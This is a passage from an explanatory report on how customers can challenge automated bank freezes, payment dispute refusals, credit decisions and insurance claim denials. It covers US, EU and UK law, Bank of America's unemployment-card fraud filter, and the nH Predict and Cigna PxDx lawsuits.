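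Banks reasonably argue that if staff explain most freezes and stay silent only about the ones they have reported as suspicious, the silence alerts the suspect. This is a reason to treat all customers with frozen accounts alike, which a bank can do by telling every one of them what it has blocked, which payments still work, what documents would help, when it will next decide and where to complain. None of this information reveals a report or a fraud signal.

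For ordinary card payments, the bank can say more once it has confirmed the customer's identity. Alder could immediately tell the woman that it suspected fraud and that her credit limit wasn't the problem, and ask her to confirm the order in its app. Once she has, it could add that the shop and the delivery address were new. A thief who has only her card number couldn't confirm the order, so wouldn't learn these details. If Alder suspects that someone has taken over her phone as well, it should check with her through another channel before explaining anything.

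The hardest case is a customer whom the bank suspects of committing the fraud herself, because verifying her identity doesn't make it safer to explain the refusal to her. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment offers a possible model, in which the bank shows its evidence to an authority or court that decides what she may see. That judgment dealt with trade secrets, and the GDPR lets national law restrict access to prevent crime, so it doesn't settle what a bank must disclose in fraud cases. A bank that answers every such request with the same refusal still takes a risk, because the court objected to a blanket exclusion. The bank should at least record its specific reasons on the day of the freeze, before a complaint gives anyone a motive to change them.

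## What evidence a bank customer can demand in a dispute

The reasons for a refusal help a customer much more if she can check the evidence behind them. How much of that evidence she can see depends largely on what she is disputing. In the United States, a customer who reports that someone has taken money from her account can demand the documents the bank relied on, and the bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer. A loan applicant whom the bank turns down can correct her data but can't make the bank defend its decision.

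The stronger rights come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E. Both cover debit and prepaid cards, cash machines and most other electronic transfers to or from a consumer's account. Credit cards come under a different law. A declined payment isn't on Regulation E's list of errors, so a false decline doesn't start the dispute procedure. The procedure still matters for automatic refusals because a bank can use a score or a rule to refuse a refund.

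### A disputed withdrawal, step by step

Suppose Alder Card also issues debit cards, and a customer finds that someone has withdrawn $600 from her account at a cash machine 80 miles from her home. She phones Alder on Monday 2 March 2026.

Her call is a notice of error, the legal term for a customer's report that an electronic transfer was wrong or unauthorised. The bank must receive it within 60 days after sending the statement that shows the withdrawal, according to Benton (2025) in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*. She must identify herself and her account and say why she thinks there is an error. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a customer who only asks whether a payment went through, without asserting an error, doesn't start the error resolution procedure.

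Alder must then begin investigating promptly. It may ask her to confirm the report in writing within 10 business days, but it can't wait for the letter to start. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* (Sonbuchner, 2025), a Federal Reserve examiner's account of common violations, lists other conditions that banks may not impose before investigating, such as a visit to a branch, a notarised affidavit, a police report or an attempt to settle with the shop.

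If Alder takes all the time it is allowed, the dispute runs like this:

| Latest date | What Alder must do |
|---|---|
| Monday 16 March (10 business days) | Finish investigating, or return the $600 provisionally and continue |
| Wednesday 18 March | Tell her the amount and date of the provisional credit |
| Thursday 16 April (45 calendar days) | Finish the longer investigation |
| Friday 17 April | Correct the error, if it has found one |
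| Tuesday 21 April | Report its findings |

The customer can spend the provisional credit while the bank investigates, though the bank may hold back up to $50 in some cases. The bank doesn't have to give the credit if it asked for written confirmation and the customer didn't send it. The time limits are longer for new accounts, and the 45-day limit on investigations becomes 90 days for foreign transfers and debit card purchases in shops.

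If Alder decides there was no error, it must explain its findings in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it relied on. It can take back the provisional credit, but for five business days it must honour cheques and pre-authorised payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees. According to Sonbuchner, if Alder tells her that the credit is final, it generally can't reverse the credit, even if it later learns that she made the withdrawal herself.

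These rules give a bank a reason to refuse quickly, because it owes provisional credit only if it takes more than 10 business days to decide. The US Code's *Error resolution* (2020) counters this incentive. A customer who sues can get triple damages if the bank gave no provisional credit within ten days and either did not investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for rejecting her claim.

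### Can a score prove that the customer authorised the payment?

The statute, as published by GovInfo, puts the burden of proof on the bank in any legal action over a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer. Benton applies the same rule to the bank's own investigation, so the customer doesn't have to prove that she was at home. If Alder can't establish that she authorised the withdrawal, it must treat the withdrawal as unauthorised and refund her, less any part of the loss that the law makes her bear.

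Even a fraud score that is perfectly calibrated for payments in general can be badly wrong about disputed ones, because fraud victims are much more likely to complain than other customers. Alder's fraud team therefore can't conclude from the withdrawal's score of 0.03 that there is a 97% chance it was genuine. In Alder's month of card payments, those scoring below 0.05 included 200 frauds and 996,600 legitimate payments. Suppose all 200 victims complain, and so does one legitimate customer in 10,000, by mistake or dishonestly. Alder then receives about 300 disputes over low-scoring payments, and two-thirds of them are justified.

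A better tool would be a second model, trained on past disputes to estimate how likely a claim is to be false. Suppose Alder rejects 1,000 claims that this model scores at 0.90. A civil court normally asks only what is more likely than not, so Alder could argue that 90% is more than enough. But 100 of those customers are honest, and Alder has the same evidence against them as against the other 900, so the score does not show that any particular customer made the withdrawal.

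The bank has a separate duty to investigate, which even a very accurate score doesn't satisfy. Benton lists records that a reasonable investigation may cover, including the account's recent history and how far the transaction was from the customer's home and usual area. The bank may not look only at the payment instruction if its other records on the account could help settle the claim. In Alder's case, the 80 miles count in the customer's favour, and a camera image from the cash machine might resolve the dispute.

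Regulation E doesn't require a person to investigate a dispute. A system that retrieved the camera image, compared locations, checked how the machine read the card and recorded each finding might well carry out a reasonable investigation. Those findings would then be the evidence, and the score would summarize them. Refunds are even easier to automate, because a bank can skip the investigation if it corrects the error as the customer alleged. A bank can therefore safely use a score to pay a claim quickly, but a score is a poor basis for refusing one.

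### Is a fraud score a document?

The customer can ask for copies of "all documents" that the bank relied on to conclude there was no error. The statute doesn't mention scores, and a bank could argue that a number in a database isn't a document.

That argument looks weak. Regulation E's official commentary requires a bank that relied on data stored on magnetic tape to convert it into readable form, for example by printing it and explaining any codes. If data on a tape is covered, a stored score should be too. A customer whose claim Alder rejected because of a score could ask for a page showing the score, the threshold and the meaning of any reason codes. Her case for seeing the model is much weaker, because Alder relied on the model's output for her claim, and she would learn little about the withdrawal from its code.

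The customer's right to documents contains no exception for trade secrets or fraud controls. A bank can keep its scores confidential if it uses them only to decide which claims to examine first and bases each decision on records it is willing to show. This would benefit both sides because location records and camera images are more useful to the customer than a score and reveal less about the bank's model.

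A bank that rejects claims without investigating them may have no documents to send the customer. Bank of America's standard denial letter told customers they could request the "documents, if any" on which it had relied. The case involving that letter is the best-documented example of a bank using a filter instead of investigating claims.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 states, including California. The pandemic had put millions of people out of work, and reports of stolen benefits rose sharply that summer. Until late September, the bank's investigations of these reports could include comparing the transaction's location with the customer's home, checking camera footage from its own cash machines and contacting the customer.

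According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank replaced those steps on 28 September 2020 with an automated filter that looked for three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred. It usually froze the customer's account as well, so she could not reach her existing benefits or receive new ones. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

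The filter was cruder than a score. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025) describes the first indicator as covering "PIN enabled transactions claiming a PIN compromise". Reporting an unauthorised cash machine withdrawal was enough to trigger it, so a customer whose card a thief had copied would always fail the filter, whatever else the bank's records showed.

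Lindsay McClure told the court that she was about 127 miles away when someone withdrew $1,003 from her account. A bank representative promised her a thorough investigation lasting 30 to 45 business days, but the denial letter was dated the next business day. The only explanation in the letter was the bank's belief that the account or the claim had been "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity".

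The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". It kept relying on the filter alone until 8 June 2021, for claims from more than 100,000 cardholders.

According to the order, the filter wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims. The order doesn't give the number rejected correctly, so nobody can calculate the filter's rate of false declines from it. The figure does allow a rough check on "unmanageable". If each of the 188,000 claims had taken an hour to review, the work would have occupied about 130 people full time over those 36 weeks. The true workload was larger, because investigators would also have had to review the false claims. A bank with $2.5 trillion in assets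 could have afforded even several times that many people, though hiring and training them during a surge would have been hard.

The bank also ran the filter on claims going back to April 2020 and reversed more than 11,000 that it had already investigated and paid. Kuang Ting Chong had reported a $1,000 withdrawal in a city where he didn't normally use his card, and on 2 September the bank told him that his refund was permanent. A month later it took the money back. His balance fell below zero, and his next benefits went towards the debt. He sued in November, and in December the bank refunded him again. The CFPB called the reversals abusive, because customers had no way to protect themselves against them. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected a reversal only if the customer asked it to reconsider.

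### The routes back

Wrongly rejected customers then had to find someone who could reverse the decision. California cardholders couldn't file a claim online or at a branch. They had to phone a general call centre, which transferred them to a claims unit. That unit closed on Sundays, although the bank had advertised help with transactions at all hours. Callers waited nearly two hours on average to reach it in early summer 2020 and over an hour that autumn. Stephanie Moore told the court she called at least 15 times. She asked for documents about the investigation and never received any.

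The bank generally sent California customers who wanted their accounts unfrozen to the state's Employment Development Department to prove who they were. In August 2020 the department was answering and resolving only 1% of incoming calls. The bank had been in constant contact with the department that summer but hadn't mentioned its plans to introduce a filter and freeze accounts. Until March 2021, the only customers who could avoid the department were those whose hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

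The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* acknowledges that many criminals had obtained benefits and then filed false claims to get more. In a later court filing, quoted in American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, the bank described "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history". The fraud justified flagging claims for review, and perhaps some short holds, but it doesn't explain why customers had no working way to prove their identity to the bank. On 18 March 2021 the bank replaced its freezes with blocks that it would lift once a customer proved their identity, which suggests that it could have offered this from the start.

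On 1 June 2021, before regulators acted, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) barred the bank from considering the filter's results when it investigated or resolved claims. According to Orrick's *Bank enjoined from administering prepaid debit cards for EDD benefits* (2021), the injunction also entitled customers to a written explanation.

In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank also had to refund the disputed transfers it had wrongly refused to cover, pay each affected customer a lump sum for the harm of losing access to the account, and let customers claim more through an independent administrator. The CFPB expected these payments to total hundreds of millions of dollars. Its order forbids the bank to reject a claim or freeze an account on these benefit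 cards solely because of an automated fraud filter. That ban applies only to this bank, but all banks have the underlying duty to investigate.

The OCC has since ended its own order (Hill, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, June 2026). On 18 August 2026 a federal judge sent the main claims in the customers' lawsuit to trial, including those for triple and punitive damages, according to Altshuler Berzon, the law firm representing the customers (*Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion*). Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* reports the same outcome. The bank argues that it has already compensated everyone in full. It has also asked the court to break up the customer classes, citing new evidence of benefits fraud (Perera, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*, 2026).

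The bank had earlier argued that each customer had to show that the transfer was unauthorised. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California rejected this argument because the statute puts the burden of proof on the bank.

U.S. Bank ran similar benefit cards and also had trouble restoring access to frozen accounts. In the summer of 2020 it widened its criteria for freezing accounts and locked out tens of thousands of people who were entitled to benefits. Many had to fax three kinds of identity document, and the bank sometimes rejected the copies as illegible. It introduced a phone app for submitting the documents, but half of the submissions failed, according to its own data from December 2020. Customers whose accounts were frozen in autumn 2020 needed a month or longer on average to regain access. The bank froze some customers' accounts again after they had proved their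 identity.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) faulted U.S. Bank for not giving customers an adequate way to verify their identity, and for paying provisional credits late or not at all in more than 5,860 cases. It did not fault the criteria themselves. The bank paid a $15 million penalty and set aside $5.7 million for customers. The order was meant to last at least five years, but the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended it after less than two and waived any alleged breaches.

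### Payment disputes in the EU and the UK

The EU's 2015 payment services directive and the UK rules based on it require banks to refund customers faster. A customer must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay and within 13 months. The bank must then refund the payment by the end of the next business day. It can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the authorities. A European bank that copied Bank of America's filter would therefore have to file a report for each refund it withheld and defend its grounds.

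European law distinguishes authentication, in which the bank checks the card, PIN or phone, from authorisation, in which the customer consents to the payment. If she denies consenting, the bank must at least prove that it authenticated the payment, that it recorded the payment accurately and that no technical fault affected it. But a record that someone used her card or phone is "not necessarily" enough to prove that she authorised the payment, acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. The bank needs supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence.

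The words "not necessarily" leave room for judgement. If a payment came from the customer's usual phone, at her home, after a fingerprint check, a court may well infer that she made it. A correct PIN at a distant cash machine is weaker evidence, since a thief may have watched her type it. Under its first indicator, Bank of America treated the use of a PIN as a reason to reject the claim without looking at anything else, which the directive warns against.

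These refund rules don't help a customer who was tricked into sending the money herself, because she did authorise the payment. US law has the same gap, but the UK has partly closed it. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams for domestic transfers through Faster Payments and CHAPS, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. A bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. The bank has to prove the negligence, and it can't use this ground against a customer whose vulnerability left her unable to protect herself. If a score triggered the warning, the bank should keep the exact text the customer saw, because a log entry reading "warning shown" won't prove that the warning described her scam.

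The EU's replacement for the 2015 directive, the Payment Services Regulation, would require refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The regulation has a long transition period, so the directive still governs disputes in December 2026.

### Refused credit: correcting the file and contesting the decision

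Nobody can prove that a refused applicant would have defaulted, and no general rule requires the lender to try. The applicant's rights are mostly over data.

In the US, a bank customer can dispute an entry in her credit file. The credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and the firm that supplied the entry has to investigate too. The bureau must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify, which works somewhat like a burden of proof on the bureau and the firm. But correcting the file doesn't reopen a refused application. If a lender refused her a loan because of a false debt collection account, she has to apply again or persuade the lender to reconsider.

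In the EU and the UK, a customer can also ask the lender and the credit bureau for a copy of her personal data, normally within a month, and have mistakes corrected. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the credit agency CRIF, that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. The firm has to hand over whole documents only where she needs them to understand the data. The US document right covers what the bank relied on, while the European right covers the data the firm holds about her, even if it never used that data. A European applicant might therefore discover a suspicion score that nobody mentioned in the refusal, but she would still have to work out whether it affected the decision.

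If the refusal was significant and solely automated, the customer can also contest it and have a person intervene, under Article 22(3) of the GDPR or Article 22C of the UK GDPR. These safeguards guarantee her a reconsideration but not a loan. They are most useful when she can point to a specific error, such as a wrong income figure, so it helps to get her data and the explanation first. She can't do that if the lender gives her two weeks to contest the refusal but takes a month to send the data.

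### Frozen accounts and fraud markers

A US customer whose account is frozen has no right to documents about the freeze itself, so she is in a weak position unless she is also disputing a transfer. If the bank reports her to a bureau that tracks problem accounts, such as ChexSystems or Early Warning Services, she can see her file there and dispute it as she would a credit report. Otherwise she can complain to the bank or its regulators, or sue.

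Since October 2024, a UK bank has been able to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. It must tell her about the delay, the reason and what it needs from her, unless the law forbids this. She has fewer such guarantees if the bank imposes a freeze because it suspects the customer herself. She can request her data, but the bank may withhold anything that would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. It must judge each item separately, so it can't withhold her address history to protect a fraud score.

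A UK customer can take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. Before that, the bank normally has 15 business days to give its final answer to a payment complaint. The ombudsman's decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The service can also accept evidence in confidence and give the customer only a summary, which is most useful when the bank suspects the customer herself. EU countries have their own complaint bodies, but many can only recommend an outcome.

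When a customer complains about a fraud marker, the ombudsman holds the bank to a high standard of evidence. Firms record these markers on Cifas, a UK database they use to warn each other about fraud. A marker can stay there for six years, and a marked customer may struggle to open any bank account. Before recording one, a firm must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud, and its evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous enough to report to the police with confidence. Suspicion alone doesn't meet this standard. Where stolen money has passed through an account, the bank must show that the money was stolen and that the customer knew, or at least suspected, that it wasn't legitimate.

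Suppose a student receives £900 from a stranger and passes it on, and the account then scores 0.80 on Alder's model for money laundering. The model estimates that 20 of every 100 customers with that score are innocent. The score is a good reason to hold the £900 and ask the student about it. But to justify a marker, Alder needs evidence about the student, such as messages offering a fee for the use of the account, or a false answer about where the money came from.

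### What the bank has to store

Most of these rights depend on a record that the bank makes before anyone complains. Suppose the woman with the $640 camera asks in June why Alder refused her payment in March. Alder has retrained its model twice since then and lowered its threshold from 0.30 to 0.25. Her delivery address is no longer new, because she has used it for other orders. If Alder runs the payment through its current system, it might score 0.19 and pass. That score, though accurate for June, would not explain the refusal in March.

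Alder therefore has to save the inputs as they were when it made the decision, along with the score, the model version, the threshold, any fixed rule that was triggered and the action that followed. It needs to take particular care with outside inputs, because a vendor may update its list of suspicious devices every hour and keep no old copies. Alder should also record whether a person took part and what that person looked at. Even a perfect log of the filter alone would have helped Bank of America's customers little, because it would have shown only that an indicator had been triggered.

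Storage costs don't justify discarding evidence, since a million payments a month at two kilobytes each take up about two gigabytes. Privacy law is a more serious constraint because it forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Regulation E requires banks to keep evidence of compliance for at least two years, and European customers have up to 13 months to report a payment. If a bank places a six-year fraud marker, it should keep the supporting evidence for as long as the marker lasts. Alder can delete the detailed inputs for undisputed payments once the time for complaints has passed, and keep those for open disputes.

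The record should also cover what happens after the refusal. The CFPB required U.S. Bank to log how long each affected account stayed frozen, and to keep every complaint with its response. Without those dates, a bank can't tell a customer when it reviewed her case or work out what it owes her for the delay.

| Dispute | What the customer can get | What the bank may withhold | What it must have stored |
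|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transfer, US | Written findings; the documents relied on; a refund unless the bank proves authorisation | Records it didn't rely on; any report of suspicious activity | Transaction and location data, how the card was read, camera images; any score, threshold, model version or rule used to reject the claim |
| Unauthorised payment, EU and UK | A refund by the next business day, with a narrow exception for suspected fraud; a copy of her data | Data covered by crime-prevention exemptions; trade secrets, subject to review | Authentication log, device and location data; score, threshold, model version, rule; grounds for suspicion and the report to the authorities |
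| Scam payment, UK | Reimbursement up to £85,000 unless an exception applies | Details of fraud controls that would help criminals | The warning as she saw it, her response, the time, the score or rule that triggered it, the threshold and the model version |
| Refused credit | US: credit file and its correction. EU and UK: also her data, and human intervention if the decision was solely automated | US: the lender's pass mark and model. EU and UK: trade secrets, if an authority or court agrees in the EU, or an exemption applies in the UK | Application and bureau data as received, score, model version, threshold, rule, reasons given, any human review |
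| Frozen account or fraud marker | US: specialist bureau file, if there is one. UK: her data, and an ombudsman's decision. EU: her data, and a complaint body | Suspicious activity reports; evidence that would prejudice an investigation | Inputs, score, model version, threshold and rule at the time of the freeze; evidence about the customer's own conduct; dates of each review and release |

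## Refused insurance claims and how they are challenged

A US bank that refuses to refund a disputed payment has to show that the customer authorised it. An insurer that refuses a claim usually has to cite a policy term, so the dispute may be about whether a burst pipe or a flood ruined a kitchen, or whether a patient still needs daily nursing. Insurers use scores at several stages of a claim, although a score can't settle either of these questions. In the best-known US lawsuits, the two sides disagree about whether software or a doctor made the decision.

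### Where scores enter a claim

Suppose Alder also sells travel insurance to its cardholders, and one of them claims $300 for a lost suitcase. Alder's system checks that her policy covered the date of the trip, and a model estimates the chance that the claim is invalid. Alder pays within minutes if the estimate is low, but sends the claim to an investigator if it is high. Insurers call sending a claim to an investigator a fraud referral.

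Larger claims involve more software. A car insurer may use one model to estimate the cost of a repair from photographs and parts prices, and another to decide whether the claim needs a specialist. A health insurer may use software to predict whether a treatment is medically necessary or how long the patient will need it. Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) reports that NAIC surveys found that AI is widely used to estimate losses and sort claims in home and car insurance. It gives the average time to resolve a US car claim, 22.3 days, as a reason for insurers' interest in speed.

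An estimate can reduce what a claimant receives without anyone recording a denial. If the software estimates a repair at $8,000 and the garage charges $11,000, an insurer that pays only the estimate has refused $3,000 of the claim, but its records show only a payment.

### Why paying is easier to automate than denying

If investigating the suitcase claim would cost Alder $60 and would always expose an invalid claim, paying without investigating is cheaper whenever the chance that the claim is invalid is below 60/300, or 20%. Alder bears the cost of its mistakes, and it can check a sample of paid claims afterwards to test whether the model is still accurate.

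The same reasoning doesn't justify an automatic denial, even at a score of 0.90. Alder owes the money if the policy covers the loss, however many similar claims were invalid. The policyholder normally has to show that the policy covers her loss, and the insurer has to prove any exclusion it relies on. The score doesn't prove an exclusion or contain an account of what happened to this suitcase.

Most US states also forbid insurers to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation. If an insurer is found to have acted in bad faith, the court can often award more than the policy would have paid, so wrongly denying a $300 claim may cost the insurer far more than $300.

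Some denials need very little judgement. For example, a fixed rule can detect that a travel policy expired two months before the trip. Even then, the insurer may have credited the customer's renewal payment to the wrong account, so it should let the customer produce a receipt before it closes the claim.

### The dispute over nH Predict

The most closely watched case involves Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, which is the US government's health insurance for older people. Many patients move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides during the stay how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) filed by two patients' estates, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function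 with a database of six million other patients.

One of those patients was Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing facility from 1 July, then stopped on 20 July, saying more days were not medically necessary. According to the complaint, his therapist's notes still recorded weakness and limited movement, and UnitedHealth did not review them. His appeal failed. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of health insurers, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

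The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors and disciplined staff who did not follow it. They rely on reporting by the news site STAT, which obtained internal documents about a target for the length of stays. According to a news report republished by the AI Incident Database, the target was to keep stays within 3% of the projected days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023.

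One percent of a 20-day projection is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to a case manager's average across patients. A manager who let one patient stay longer would then have to move others out sooner. Such a target would give staff a strong reason to follow the tool even if they were formally free to ignore it.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases them on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives the fullest account of its position. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria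 to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge, for example by arranging help at home, and to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs the facility, though they make the final choice of date.

Using the tool to schedule reviews somewhat weakens UnitedHealth's defence. A doctor can end coverage only after a coordinator has reviewed the case and referred it. If the tool brings that review forward, it can shorten the stay even though the doctor never sees its output.

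There is some outside evidence that nH Predict shortens stays. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* summarises a peer-reviewed study in which the tool reduced coverage of post-hospital care by 13%. Patients were about as likely as before to enter a nursing facility, but the share staying more than 30 days fell by 56% (7.1 percentage points). This pattern fits a tool that affects reviews during the stay, but it doesn't show whether patients needed the extra days.

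### What the court has decided so far

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed two of the plaintiffs' seven claims to proceed. The judge dismissed the claim of insurance bad faith because the Medicare Act overrides state law on matters that federal Medicare standards already regulate, and the claim would have required him to decide whether the denials, or the use of nH Predict, were reasonable. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith went ahead because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions.

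A trial would therefore examine who made the decisions, not whether they were medically right. An insurer that had made no promise about who decides claims might have avoided the lawsuit.

None of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's appeals process, which patients must normally do before they sue. The judge waived the requirement because appealing would be pointless if two of their allegations were true. They allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial soon after a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages, so that none got a final ruling. Patients who couldn't afford to pay during this process went without care, and later payment could not undo that harm.

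The next major ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), settled which internal documents the plaintiffs could see:

| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors | Its source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it |
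| The AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-hospital care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Projected savings on post-hospital care, and papers on buying naviHealth for that purpose | General figures on the company's value, revenue and profits |

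Records of staff targets are more useful than source code in a dispute about who decided to refuse a claim. If the plaintiffs wanted to prove that nH Predict makes poor predictions, they would need the data and rules that UnitedHealth may withhold.

The order also lets the plaintiffs compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after 2019, when it started using the tool. The order cites a US Senate report that found the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after that. But UnitedHealth handed the reviews to naviHealth at the same time, so the tool alone may not explain the rise.

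The plaintiffs still need the court's permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for it and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed. UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed this on 1 September and told the parties to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, listed another scheduling order on 18 September but no ruling on the class by mid-October. No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true.

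### Cigna's batches

*The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) describes *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a lawsuit that patients filed in a federal court in California in July 2023. The patients allege that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors sign denials in batches without reading patients' files.

The complaint relies on ProPublica's reporting that Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each, according to *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* (Recamara, 2026). At that speed, the reviews took about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, the equivalent of about 30 doctors working full time for those two months.

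Cigna calls the lawsuit baseless and says PxDx doesn't use AI and applies to only a small subset of claims. In March 2025, a federal judge let the case proceed. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a lawsuit similar to the one against UnitedHealth.

Cigna's PxDx system reportedly checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna will pay for the procedure. A fixed rule can do this, so Cigna may well be right that PxDx isn't AI. But the allegation is that no doctor considered the individual claim, which could be true whether or not PxDx is AI.

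A better defence would be that the average is misleading. A doctor who spends ten minutes checking a rule and then signs 500 identical claims also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. Signing in bulk might be reasonable for a cheap blood test that the policy plainly excludes, but it is much harder to defend if the policy promises that a doctor will judge whether each patient needed the test.

### Testing the "90% error rate"

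The 90% error rate that news stories often give for nH Predict comes from the 2023 complaint, which alleges "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the figure and also alleges that over 80% of prior authorisation denials are reversed on appeal.

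Even if the 90% reversal rate is accurate, it covers only the denials that patients appealed, which were about 0.2% of the total according to the complaint. At that rate, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if none of the other 99,800 denials was wrong, to 99.98%, if all of them were.

Write *a* for the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* for the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* for the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every appeal reaches the right result, then

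share of all denials that are wrong = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

The appeal figures contain no information about *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. As the table shows, they narrow the answer very little, even where far more patients appeal.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Lokken* complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
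| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplaces, 2023 | 1% | 44% | 0.44% | 99.44% |

The Medicare Advantage figures are rounded from Potter, who reports 3.2 million denials, of which about 12% were appealed. More than 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. The marketplace figures come from the health research group KFF, as reported by Recamara. Marketplace patients appealed fewer than 1% of denials, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials that were appealed.

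The complaint also mixes two kinds of insurance. Its footnote for the 0.2% appeal rate cites KFF data on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people under 65 buy their own cover. Medicare Advantage patients appeal 12% of prior authorisation denials, about 60 times the marketplace rate. That rate still supports the plaintiffs' central argument that most patients never appeal.

Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the error rate lower among unchallenged denials. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a document that the insurer didn't have the first time. But a very sick patient may be unable to appeal a denial that was plainly wrong. The reversal rate doesn't show how much these effects matter.

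A random sample of denials can be used to estimate how many were wrong. In a 2022 study, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This error rate is serious, but far below 80 or 90%. The study covered insurers in general, so the rate for nH Predict patients could be higher or lower. An expert could estimate that rate to within about five percentage points by having independent doctors review 400 randomly chosen UnitedHealth denials.

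### What evidence a claimant can demand

A patient with health insurance from a private employer has unusually strong rights to documents. Under the rules of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the denial letter must give the specific reasons and the plan terms behind them. It must also include any internal rule or guideline that the plan relied on, or offer a free copy. A threshold that decided the claim looks like an internal rule, so the patient has a good argument for seeing it. US lenders, by contrast, do not have to disclose the score an applicant needed to pass.

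She can also get a free copy of her claim file, which includes everything the plan considered or generated while deciding, even material it didn't rely on. This right is broader than that of a bank customer disputing a transfer, who can ask only for the documents the bank relied on. If an employer plan produced a length-of-stay prediction for her case, it could hardly withhold the prediction because the doctor ignored it.

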